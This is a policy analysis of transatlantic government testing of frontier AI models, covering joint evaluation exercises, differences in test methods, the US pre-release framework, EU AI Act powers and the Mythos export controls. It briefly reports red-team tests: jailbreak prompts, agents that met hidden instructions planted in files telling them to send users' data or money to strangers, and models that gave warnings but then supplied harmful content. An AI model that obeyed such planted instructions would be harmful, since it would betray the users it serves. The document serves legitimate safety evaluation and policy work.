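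The United States was the network's first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Swift (2024) reported for the news service MLex, in *Need for global AI safety-testing harmony voiced at initial meeting*, that the participants wanted common testing methods and hoped to avoid a "patchwork" of national regimes. President Trump had won the election two weeks before the meeting, and it was unclear whether the United States would stay in the network.

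It did stay in the network, which changed its name in December 2025. Members meeting in San Diego dropped "safety" and called themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The Commerce Department had made a similar change six months earlier, when it turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI.

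CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's participation as a way to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That rationale is compatible with shared measurement but gives CAISI no reason to help a foreign regulator enforce its rules. Both the United States and the EU were still members when the network met in Seoul in July 2026.

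### The three joint tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each member did in each exercise. The table combines that record with the test designs.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 for the language tests | Two unnamed models as agents; two unnamed open-weight models for hacking |
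| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, exam questions | Harmful requests; cybersecurity | Fraud and data leaks; hacking puzzles |
| Languages | 14 for the exam questions | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; United Kingdom for cybersecurity | Singapore; United Kingdom for cybersecurity |
| US role | Led and ran tests | Comments on the cybersecurity analysis | Did not take part |
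| AI Office role | Not recorded | Comments on the discussions and cybersecurity analysis | Ran hacking tests and analyzed the logs |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise, a trial run in which American, British and Singaporean experts tested one of Meta's open models on three public benchmarks and met weekly to compare their work. They knew that two of the benchmarks were too easy to reveal much about the model, but their purpose was to find out whether three institutes could test the same model and get the same results.

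The three teams' first results differed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The Americans measured 96.4 percent, the British 94.8 percent and the Singaporeans 89.9 percent, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They then shared their code, read the model's answers together and found two causes of the differences. The teams had set different limits on answer length, and their programs extracted the final number from the text in different ways. After Singapore corrected its test, the model's score there rose to 96.2 percent.

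The second exercise tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that the institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts on violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards worked slightly less well in most languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaking. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

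The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. In the one on fraud and data leaks, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each language. In some tasks, the user asked outright for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. One model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other 23 percent.

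These rates partly reflect how well the agents could carry out tasks, so they are less alarming than they look beside those from the second exercise. An agent could fail an ambiguous task because it couldn't operate a tool, and in English about 30 percent of attempts at innocent tasks failed in execution. Seah and colleagues warn against comparing the results directly with the earlier ones, though they think agents may really be harder to make safe.

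The hacking strand matters more for catastrophic risk. Britain, Australia and the AI Office tested two open-weight models on Intercode, a set of 79 tasks, and Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text. Before varying the settings, the teams gave each model ten attempts per task. In one set of these runs, the better model succeeded in about 68 percent of its Intercode attempts and 10 percent of its Cybench attempts.

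Over these eight months, the United States went from leading the first exercise to commenting on the second and taking no part in the third, while the AI Office went from no recorded role to running models itself. No published report shows both running models in the same exercise. The evidence on the US role in the second exercise is thin because the main report doesn't list the United States as a participant. Adan and colleagues also caution that the reports may understate the work of members that didn't lead.

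Although the US government skipped the exercise, EU officials and the British and Australian testers used a version of Cybench and accompanying agents that CAISI had written and published. The EU can evidently use American test code without a formal dialogue, as long as the code's owner keeps publishing it. CAISI has reportedly since stopped publishing its research, which puts this kind of cooperation at risk.

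The AI Office has not yet designed a test for the network. Adan and colleagues use the office as their example of "execution without design", meaning that it runs tests whose content others chose. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the office's role in grander terms, crediting it with "deep technical expertise". Running the evaluations gave the office practice it would need as a regulator. France contributed more to the design, including tasks, tools and its own variations of the fraud test.

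None of the reports describes a test of an unreleased model. The models they name all had published weights, so the institutes did not have to negotiate access with a company. The United States has gone further with Britain than with the EU. In 2024 the US and UK institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They ran "separate but complementary tests" and shared the results, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The tests covered biology as well as hacking. The AI Office and its American counterpart have published nothing similar.

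By October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no fourth joint exercise. The network's published testing stopped more than a year ago and covered only models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Its lasting value is in what the testers learned about testing methods.

### Why two competent testers get different results

Bugs explain only some of the differences between testers' results. Others come from how testers prompt the model. In the first exercise, the three institutes also gave the model SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's, though none of the institutes had made a mistake. The Americans had spent time improving their prompts, gave the model detailed instructions and let it reason step by step, while the British gave it basic instructions and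 no examples.

The American and British scores differed by 9.4 points, though their published margins of error were only 0.3 and 0.4 points. These margins cover chance variation under one team's method, but not the effect of choosing a different method, which here was more than 20 times as large. A regulator who saw only one of the scores would be far too confident in it.

The right prompt depends on the purpose of the test. A test of how a model serves ordinary users should use ordinary prompts. In a test for catastrophic risk, the tester should usually try hard to get the best performance out of the model, because a determined attacker will do the same. CAISI and the AI Office would have to agree on how hard to try, because otherwise whichever tried harder would find the same model more dangerous.

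The tools an agent is given can also affect its results, although they mattered less in July 2025 than the testers expected. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents usually found another way to run them, such as starting Python from the command line. But on Intercode, working without the tool took 13 times as much text for one model and 120 times as much for the other. Under a tight limit on text, a tester might have mistaken the effect of the missing tool for a lack of skill.

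Governments therefore also need to agree on how many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a model may use in a test. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, but the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, warns that more capable models might make better use of a higher limit. A limit that was generous in 2025 could hide some of a newer model's ability.

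Joint test results can also be misreported. Seah and colleagues found that raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, made model E perform worse but barely affected model F. The UK AISI summary of the same exercise reverses the two models, presumably because someone swapped the labels. A reader with only the summary would adjust the temperature of the wrong model.

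#### The number of attempts

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of completing a dangerous hacking task on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the probability that it succeeds at least once is about 65 percent. In general, a model with success rate *p* succeeds at least once in *k* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

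| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, if each attempt succeeds 1% of the time | If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |

Suppose that CAISI and the AI Office both call a model dangerous if it completes the task more than half the time. CAISI allows ten attempts and counts any success, while the AI Office measures the average success rate per attempt. For the same model, CAISI would report 65 percent and call it dangerous, while the AI Office would report 10 percent and would not. Neither would have made an error, so the agencies would also need to agree on the number of attempts for a shared threshold to give consistent results.

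How many attempts a test should allow depends on the crime. A hacker can often try again easily and can tell when an attack has worked, so it is sensible to measure whether the model succeeds at least once in many attempts. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen might lose weeks on each failure and not know which step went wrong. In that case the single-attempt success rate is probably a better measure of the danger, and the ten-attempt rate would exaggerate it.

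On real benchmarks, a model's chance of success differs from task to task. The better model averaged roughly 10 percent on Cybench, which has 40 puzzles. If it had a 10 percent chance on each puzzle, it would solve about 26 of them at least once in ten attempts. If it always solved four and never the other 36, it would have the same average but still solve only four after ten attempts. Because the average alone can't distinguish a model that could solve most tasks given enough attempts from one that reliably solves a few easy ones, testers need to share their results for each task.

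In the Intercode results, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. These tasks count as successes if one success is enough, and as failures if the model must succeed every time. The choice between those two rules changes that model's score by 57 percentage points and the other model's by 49. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises report the chance of at least one success in a fixed number of attempts.

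#### Who marks the answers

Deciding whether an agent behaved safely is much harder than scoring a puzzle with one correct answer, and there are far too many answers for people to read them all. Testers therefore often use another model as a judge. In the third exercise, one judge disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 percent of cases and the other in about 28 percent. The judges were usually more lenient. In some cases they did not penalize an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask the user a question, which the human reviewers counted as partial compliance.

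Judges also had trouble in the second exercise. Models often opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful information, and the judge based its rating on the warning. Disagreement with humans reached 18.9 percent in Japanese. Two governments that used different judges could easily report different levels of safety for the same model, and both reports might overstate its safety.

Human reviewers judge a model's answers by their own country's law and culture. Canada's reviewers assessed answers in Cantonese as they would apply to immigrants from Hong Kong living in Canada, and some of the requests in the test were not malicious under Canadian law. Vij and colleagues describe similar trouble with borderline cases elsewhere. American and European reviewers would probably disagree more about privacy or copyright than about whether a model had helped someone make nerve gas, which is a good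 reason to start any joint work with weapons and hacking.

### From shared tests to common standards

The network's members have begun to write these lessons down, publishing a first list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026 and completing their first full guidance in July. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members recommend that evaluators define what they want to measure, record the settings used to produce the answers and the criteria used to score them, and keep adjusting the test until the model performs as well as the test's purpose requires. The guidance is mainly for private evaluators who test models for companies and governments.

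The United States clearly influenced this guidance, which builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document on benchmark tests that CAISI released in draft. NIST had already noted with satisfaction that the February list reflected many of CAISI's projects. The administration wants American practice to shape the world's AI standards, and this was an easy success for it. It also gives Washington a reason to stay in the network even if it has no interest in European regulation.

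But the guidance leaves out most of the tests that matter for catastrophic risk. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) covers automated tests that use existing multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It excludes tests of agents, red-teaming (in which experts attack a model's safeguards) and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something they couldn't do alone. It also gives no advice on interpreting results, so two governments could both follow it and still disagree about whether a model makes a biological attack more likely. The members plan to work on agents next.

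Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, except for sensitive material such as test questions about weapons and details of successful jailbreaks. CAISI and the AI Office would need exactly that material to check each other's most important results. They would need a confidential way to exchange it, which the network's public guidance cannot provide.

A test method could be adopted more widely if it became part of a formal standard. In March 2025 NIST began a project to write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it submits to the private bodies where companies and experts agree on final texts. One of its first two topics was the testing and evaluation of AI. The natural place to submit such a draft is the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organizations. Both American and European experts sit on that committee.

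A testing method that becomes an international standard could then enter EU law. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have long-standing agreements with ISO and IEC that let them adopt international standards as European ones. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows a European standard the Commission has formally accepted is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. A test first drafted in the United States could therefore help a developer satisfy the AI Office without a treaty or US endorsement of the AI Act.

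This route is slow, however, because standards bodies work by consensus and often take years, while testers had to rethink their methods between exercises held only months apart. The Commission could also refuse to accept a standard it considered too weak. A standard is best suited to the stable parts of testing, such as how to record settings and report the number of attempts, because the tasks themselves will need replacing too often to be standardized.

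### How much the technical work is worth

Giambertoni's RAND study of July 2026 gives the strongest reason to persist. It finds that compatible evaluations and standards would benefit the United States in all four of its scenarios, as would protecting the supply of the machines that make advanced chips. No other form of cooperation does so. RAND recommends starting both now and delaying three other efforts until it becomes clearer how far open models trail closed ones and whether general or specialized AI earns larger profits.

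The reasoning fits the joint tests well. If the best models stay closed, governments will depend on what companies let them examine, and comparable methods will save them from repeating each other's work. If open models catch up, no government will be able to control who uses them, and each will want to know quickly what they can do. But governments may not cooperate even if they would benefit from it. Giambertoni describes the existing transatlantic institutions as "underused" and finds that they have not produced a durable partnership on AI.

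Skeptics can point out that nothing has replaced the Trade and Technology Council as a regular forum for ministers to discuss AI. Calcara warns that without more structured cooperation the relationship could drift into "managed interdependence", in which the stronger side bargains case by case. He recommends joint risk assessments and scenario planning. On this view, a network of technicians is a poor substitute because its members have no binding obligations. The United States broke no commitment when it sat out the third exercise, and it would break none by leaving the network.

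The skeptics are right that the network imposes no legal obligations, but this has also kept it alive. The administration that told CAISI to resist foreign regulation also hosted the network's meeting in San Diego, which it probably would not have done if membership had required it to accept European rules. The drawback is that members have no duty to test anything together, and they have published no joint test since July 2025.

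The AI Office could give the network's methods more weight by using them to evaluate models under the AI Act. Developers would then have to take the methods seriously whether or not the US government agreed. But CAISI might stop helping to write methods that a European regulator uses against American companies. The office would do well to start with practices that American officials have already endorsed, such as stating the number of attempts and keeping full logs.

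An inexpensive next step would be a fourth exercise in which CAISI and the AI Office both run the same hacking test. They would not need a company's permission if they used a publicly available open-weight model, and the AI Office has already used CAISI's code. They could agree on prompts, tools, attempts and scoring beforehand, run the test separately and publish both sets of results. If the scores still differed by ten points, they would at least know this before they had to judge a model whose release depended on the result.

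## Government testing before release: Washington's voluntary framework and Brussels' legal powers

The models named in the network's joint tests were already public, but unreleased models are harder to share. In the summer of 2026 the US and the EU both acquired new ways to examine frontier models, but at different stages. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the federal government early access to their most capable models. On 2 August the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand access, which it can use mainly once a model is on sale.

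### The order of 2 June

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects government secrets, decides which models qualify.

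The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and officials then choose "trusted partners", who get the model before everyone else. The order's stated aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, so the partners would presumably use the time to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

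A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days of government access, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's shorter, 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to trusted partners. News reports often describe it instead as a review before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the model may stay with them, so the government and a developer could in principle keep it from the public indefinitely. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if officials find something alarming.

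Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads this as ruling out an "FDA for AI", an idea that had circulated in Washington for weeks. But it argues that the same section creates the government benchmark a mandatory system would need to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. That is true for hacking, but the order sets up no benchmark for biological weapons or loss of control.

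### CAISI's agreements and its new supervisors

CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers predate the order. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the center test models before release since 2024, and many of the other leading developers have followed, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. These agreements are a more natural basis than the order for work with the EU, because CAISI's instructions cover biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking.

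The order never mentions CAISI, however, and gives its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role. ABC News reported in November that CAISI's budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on models.

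The White House has meanwhile brought AI testing closer to itself. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited the adviser and the director to help manage the center. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Trump, also in October, announced a group under Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary.

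A European official who wants to discuss testing therefore has several US offices to contact. CAISI has the testing experience, the NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, and the national cyber director's office deals with the companies. Security and intelligence officials now hold most of this authority, and their field is outside the AI Office's mandate.

### The secret framework

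The agencies finished the framework on time, a White House official confirmed in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The same article reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the finished text with companies. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the companies allowed to know the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and noted that American allies would be "left guessing".

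People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the voluntary US framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open models, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

The American framework's exclusion of open models is a large difference from EU law. The AI Act applies its systemic-risk duties to open and closed models alike, so an open model that can plan a serious cyberattack would concern the AI Office but fall outside the American framework. The exclusion does have one advantage for cooperation, which is that CAISI and the AI Office could test open models together without waiting for the White House's review of closed ones.

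Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) accuses the executive branch of deciding which models companies may release, when, and to whom, "almost entirely in secret". The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

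The government's letter of 30 October lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article from the small news site Bot Mutiny. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners may have a covered model before its release. The earliest message is from 25 June, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the rules for doing so.

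The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information, so a European official would probably need a security clearance to read even the rules of the American test. The government pointed to a single record for the framework's legal authority, a draft of the executive order from May, and withheld that too.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it limited the release to a small group of partners, whom it had identified to officials beforehand. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". The company said such government vetting should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, 12 days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

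*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that Washington's voluntary framework is licensing in practice. Its argument depends on the order of events. Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a request to limit its own launch. The center argues that OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that fell out with the government, and that a program is voluntary "in name only" when officials punish those who refuse.

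Critics on the right agree that the voluntary framework amounts to licensing. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise". The conservative Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objects mainly that nobody knows how to get the license. It argues that even the administration doesn't know which safety practices would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos.

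The administration answers that the framework is voluntary, and it can point to the disclaimer in the order. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, by the lawyers Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), recounts that in June the White House also denied in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of AI models. The administration's answer has a sound legal basis. The order relies on no statute, so a developer that refused to take part would break no law, and Just Security expects that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that lacked statutory authority.

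But the post was written before the GPT-5.6 launch, so it doesn't address the critics' best evidence. In September a senior official also described American review before foreign testing as "our policy with every new frontier model", which sounds more like a rule than an invitation. The critics are right that a large developer would find it hard to refuse. Their argument about motive is weaker. OpenAI may have cooperated partly because it shared the government's worries about hacking, and its full launch was approved within two weeks.

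A license normally comes with a published standard, a written decision and a right of appeal, all of which a foreign regulator can study. An informal approval gives the EU's AI Office nothing to check or cite. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to create that power by statute, with disclosure and judicial review. Such a law would also give the EU something to compare with its own.

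### What the AI Office can demand

Martino Lena notes that three consecutive articles of the AI Act set out the Commission's powers, which it exercises through the AI Office. These powers form a rough sequence.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. It must state the purpose of each request and set a deadline. The Commission has used this power first, putting questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, among others.

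Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model if the developer's documents do not contain enough information to establish whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

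Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Before the Commission uses any of these powers, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer promises there to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding. The articles use the word "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine under the Act.

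| | US framework | EU powers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, with export controls in the background | Binding, with fines |
| Who decides | NSA director designates models; White House offices deal with companies | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Models | Closed models with state-of-the-art capability, according to leaks | General-purpose models on the EU market, open or closed |
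| Risks | Hacking | All systemic risks |
| Usual timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Mainly from launch onward |
| If the model seems dangerous | The order prescribes nothing | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Published rules | The order only | The Act and the Code of Practice |

### When each government sees the model

Suppose developer B, the large company in the earlier example, plans to launch a new model worldwide on 1 June 2027. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will exceed 10²⁵ operations, which may be months before launch. The AI Office learns from the notice that a powerful model is coming, but doesn't receive the model itself.

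B joins the American framework, and the NSA's director designates the model as covered. B gives federal testers access to the model on 1 April and trusted partners access on 1 May. Its Model Report reaches the AI Office on 1 June, the day the model goes on sale in Europe. American officials therefore have access to the model two months before European officials see the results of B's own tests. If the AI Office finds the report inadequate, it must ask for documents, consult the board and demand access before it can test the model for compliance.

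The Act is unclear on whether the office could demand access in April. It defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market, and several of the Article 93 remedies, such as recall, make sense only for a model that customers already have. B is already a provider because of its older models, so the office could argue that it may ask about the next one too. B's lawyers would probably reply that the next model is not yet on the market. In any case, the Act does not require the office to approve a model before launch.

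The early access period also gives B an odd incentive to choose only American partners. If one of its trusted partners were a European bank, B would probably have placed the model on the EU market on 1 May, and its Model Report would be due a month earlier. The AI Office could remove the incentive by agreeing in advance to accept a shorter report for a small defensive preview.

### Forty people and a Hungarian proposal

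The New York Times reported in September 2026 that about 40 people work in the AI Office's safety unit. The Commission sent its first round of requests to more than 30 providers, so the unit has little more than one person for each. Not all of those providers make frontier models, and outside experts can do some of the testing. But the office's own staff still have to choose the experts, understand their results and defend decisions against developers with far more engineers and lawyers.

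Given CAISI's budget, Brussels is not clearly shorter of money than Washington. Both bodies lack resources, which is a reason to divide the work if each could trust and use the other's results.

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs, according to Martino Lena. The teams could watch how a developer tests a model, and might see the model months before a Model Report existed. They would also learn about choices that developers leave out of system cards, such as a decision to stop testing. The plan would address the AI Office's greatest weakness, which is that it gets involved too late.

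Stationing European officials in San Francisco would also need the companies' consent, because Articles 91 to 93 allow the Commission to demand information and technical access but don't give it a right to place staff there. A team large enough to follow several labs would take up much of a 40-person unit. The White House, which objected in September to British testers seeing new American models first, would be unlikely to welcome resident officials from a regulator.

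Companies have sometimes invited outside evaluators in. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Only a few days earlier, Martino Lena notes, Anthropic had not given Britain's testers access to a new model before its release. Invited evaluators can learn a great deal, but the company can end their access. Lena argues that regulators should not have to depend on companies' decisions about access, even when companies make them in good faith.

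### The British dispute

Britain should be the easiest foreign partner for American testers. Its AI Security Institute has examined leading companies' models before release almost since its creation in 2023, and it tested a Claude model alongside its American counterpart in 2024. It has no power to fine anyone or keep a product off the market.

Even so, in September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Politico reported the request on 24 September and a British official confirmed it the next day. A senior American official gave two reasons: the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies".

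Anthropic appears to have complied. It limited its Mythos 5.1 model to a set of organizations in the United States, did not give it to the institute, and said it was working with the government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. President Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, two days before the story broke, so a good political relationship evidently did not guarantee access.

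On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, described this as a softer stance on international safety work but had no immediate comment from Trump's representatives or either company. The evidence for the reversal is therefore thinner than for the original request. If the Telegraph was right, the restriction ended less than three weeks after it became public.

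The quick reversal is encouraging because it suggests the White House was willing to restore a useful relationship once the downsides became clear. But there is no sign in the reports that Britain gained a lasting right to test. An official could make the same request again before the next launch, and the companies would have the same reasons to agree.

The EU's AI Office seems better protected at first, because it can demand access by law and a company cannot refuse merely because the White House asked it to. If B has already launched its model in the EU when the White House makes that request, B would have to choose between turning it down and risking a fine of up to $150 million.

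Before launch, B can avoid the conflict by postponing its European release. The AI Office would then have little basis for demanding the model, and European customers would have to wait. The office's legal power is therefore weakest in the weeks when American officials most want exclusive access to the model. If the EU threatened to insist on early access, companies might launch later in Europe.

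Because the AI Office is also an enforcer, it will find voluntary access harder to get. A developer that shows an unfinished model to the British institute risks an awkward report, while showing it to the AI Office may give officials evidence for a later case. If CAISI helped the office, it would also face a problem with its own government, which has instructed it to resist foreign regulation.

The American reasons in September, though, concerned the order in which governments see a model and did not rule out foreign testing altogether. The EU could accept being second more easily than Britain could, because most of the AI Office's powers begin at launch, while the British institute's main value lies in testing before release.

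### What a shared test would need

The White House would have to publish the scope of its test. It could keep the questions secret, since anyone who had them could train a model to pass. But the AI Office would need to know which hacking skills the benchmark measures, which models the government tests, how hard the testers try to get the best performance and how many attempts they allow. Without those details, a statement that a model had passed would be useless in an EU risk assessment. The classified text is only seven pages long, so the government should be able to produce a public version. Protect Democracy's lawsuit might force the release of part of it, though courts can't be relied on to order the disclosure of classified material.

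Some European testers would need security clearances because the order makes the benchmarking process classified. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't mention allied governments. A 2007 agreement between the EU and the United States on protecting each other's classified information already provides a legal channel, and Commission officials can obtain clearances through their member states. A few cleared AI Office staff would be enough to begin with, but the NSA would still have to decide that they needed to know the results.

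Both sides have rules for protecting trade secrets. The American order requires protection against leaks, theft and misuse by insiders. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission and anyone else applying the Act to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. Neither set of rules addresses developers' worry that a voluntary test could lead to a fine.

The office could reduce that worry by separating its testers from its enforcement staff. The enforcement staff would have to make their own request under Article 91 before using anything from a shared test in a case. This rule would need an exception for serious danger, because a regulator can't promise to ignore evidence that a model could help cause mass deaths. Some developers would probably still refuse, but a written rule would be much better than asking them to trust the office's discretion.

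Finally, the two sides would have to agree on who sees the model first. The EU could agree to American agencies going first if they accept a deadline. The order's 30-day limit would be sensible, with the AI Office getting access when the first trusted partners do. In B's case, European testers would get the model on 1 May, a month before launch. The developer would also have to agree, so the office could offer something in return, such as counting the shared results toward the Model Report.

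The British request had no published end date, so the institute could not plan its work. If the White House won't give the EU a date either, the AI Office can still demand a thorough Model Report at launch and then test the model under Article 92. But by then the public, including any criminals among B's customers, would already have the model.

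## The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and Europe's wait for access

The EU has already waited months for an American model that worried officials on both sides of the Atlantic. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit security flaws in software better than most people. The EU wanted access for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. In June the US government placed export controls on a later version, Mythos 5, for 18 days, and barred all foreign nationals from using it for the first two weeks. ENISA was finally testing Mythos 5 in September.

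### The negotiations before the ban

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing instead of selling it to the public. In this program, companies and agencies find and fix flaws in important software before attackers discover them. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Most of the early partners were American, though Britain's AI Security Institute could also test the model, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported.

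The Commission discussed Anthropic's models with the company in April, but it had little to bargain with because it had no power to demand access until August and Mythos was not on sale in Europe. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Code of Practice, which Anthropic had promised to follow, required the company to deal with risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026).

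Pressure on Anthropic grew that spring. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Thirty members of the European Parliament called in May for ENISA to get access to Mythos. Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. That weekend the company told them it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, which would make ENISA the first EU body to get the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

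The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA could use the model securely, including how much access the American company would have to EU computer systems. ENISA most likely lost only the offer of access in the June ban, although some later reports list it among the organizations that the ban cut off. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official confirmed the agency had no active access when the offer came, and on 17 June news reports still described the two sides as having been in talks.

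### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. There was no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone.

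The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, because a customer's location or payment card doesn't reveal it. Blocking every connection from Germany would still have missed a German engineer in California, or the foreign staff of an American bank that used the model through one company account. Switching the models off was the only safe way to comply that evening.

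### Is using a model an export?

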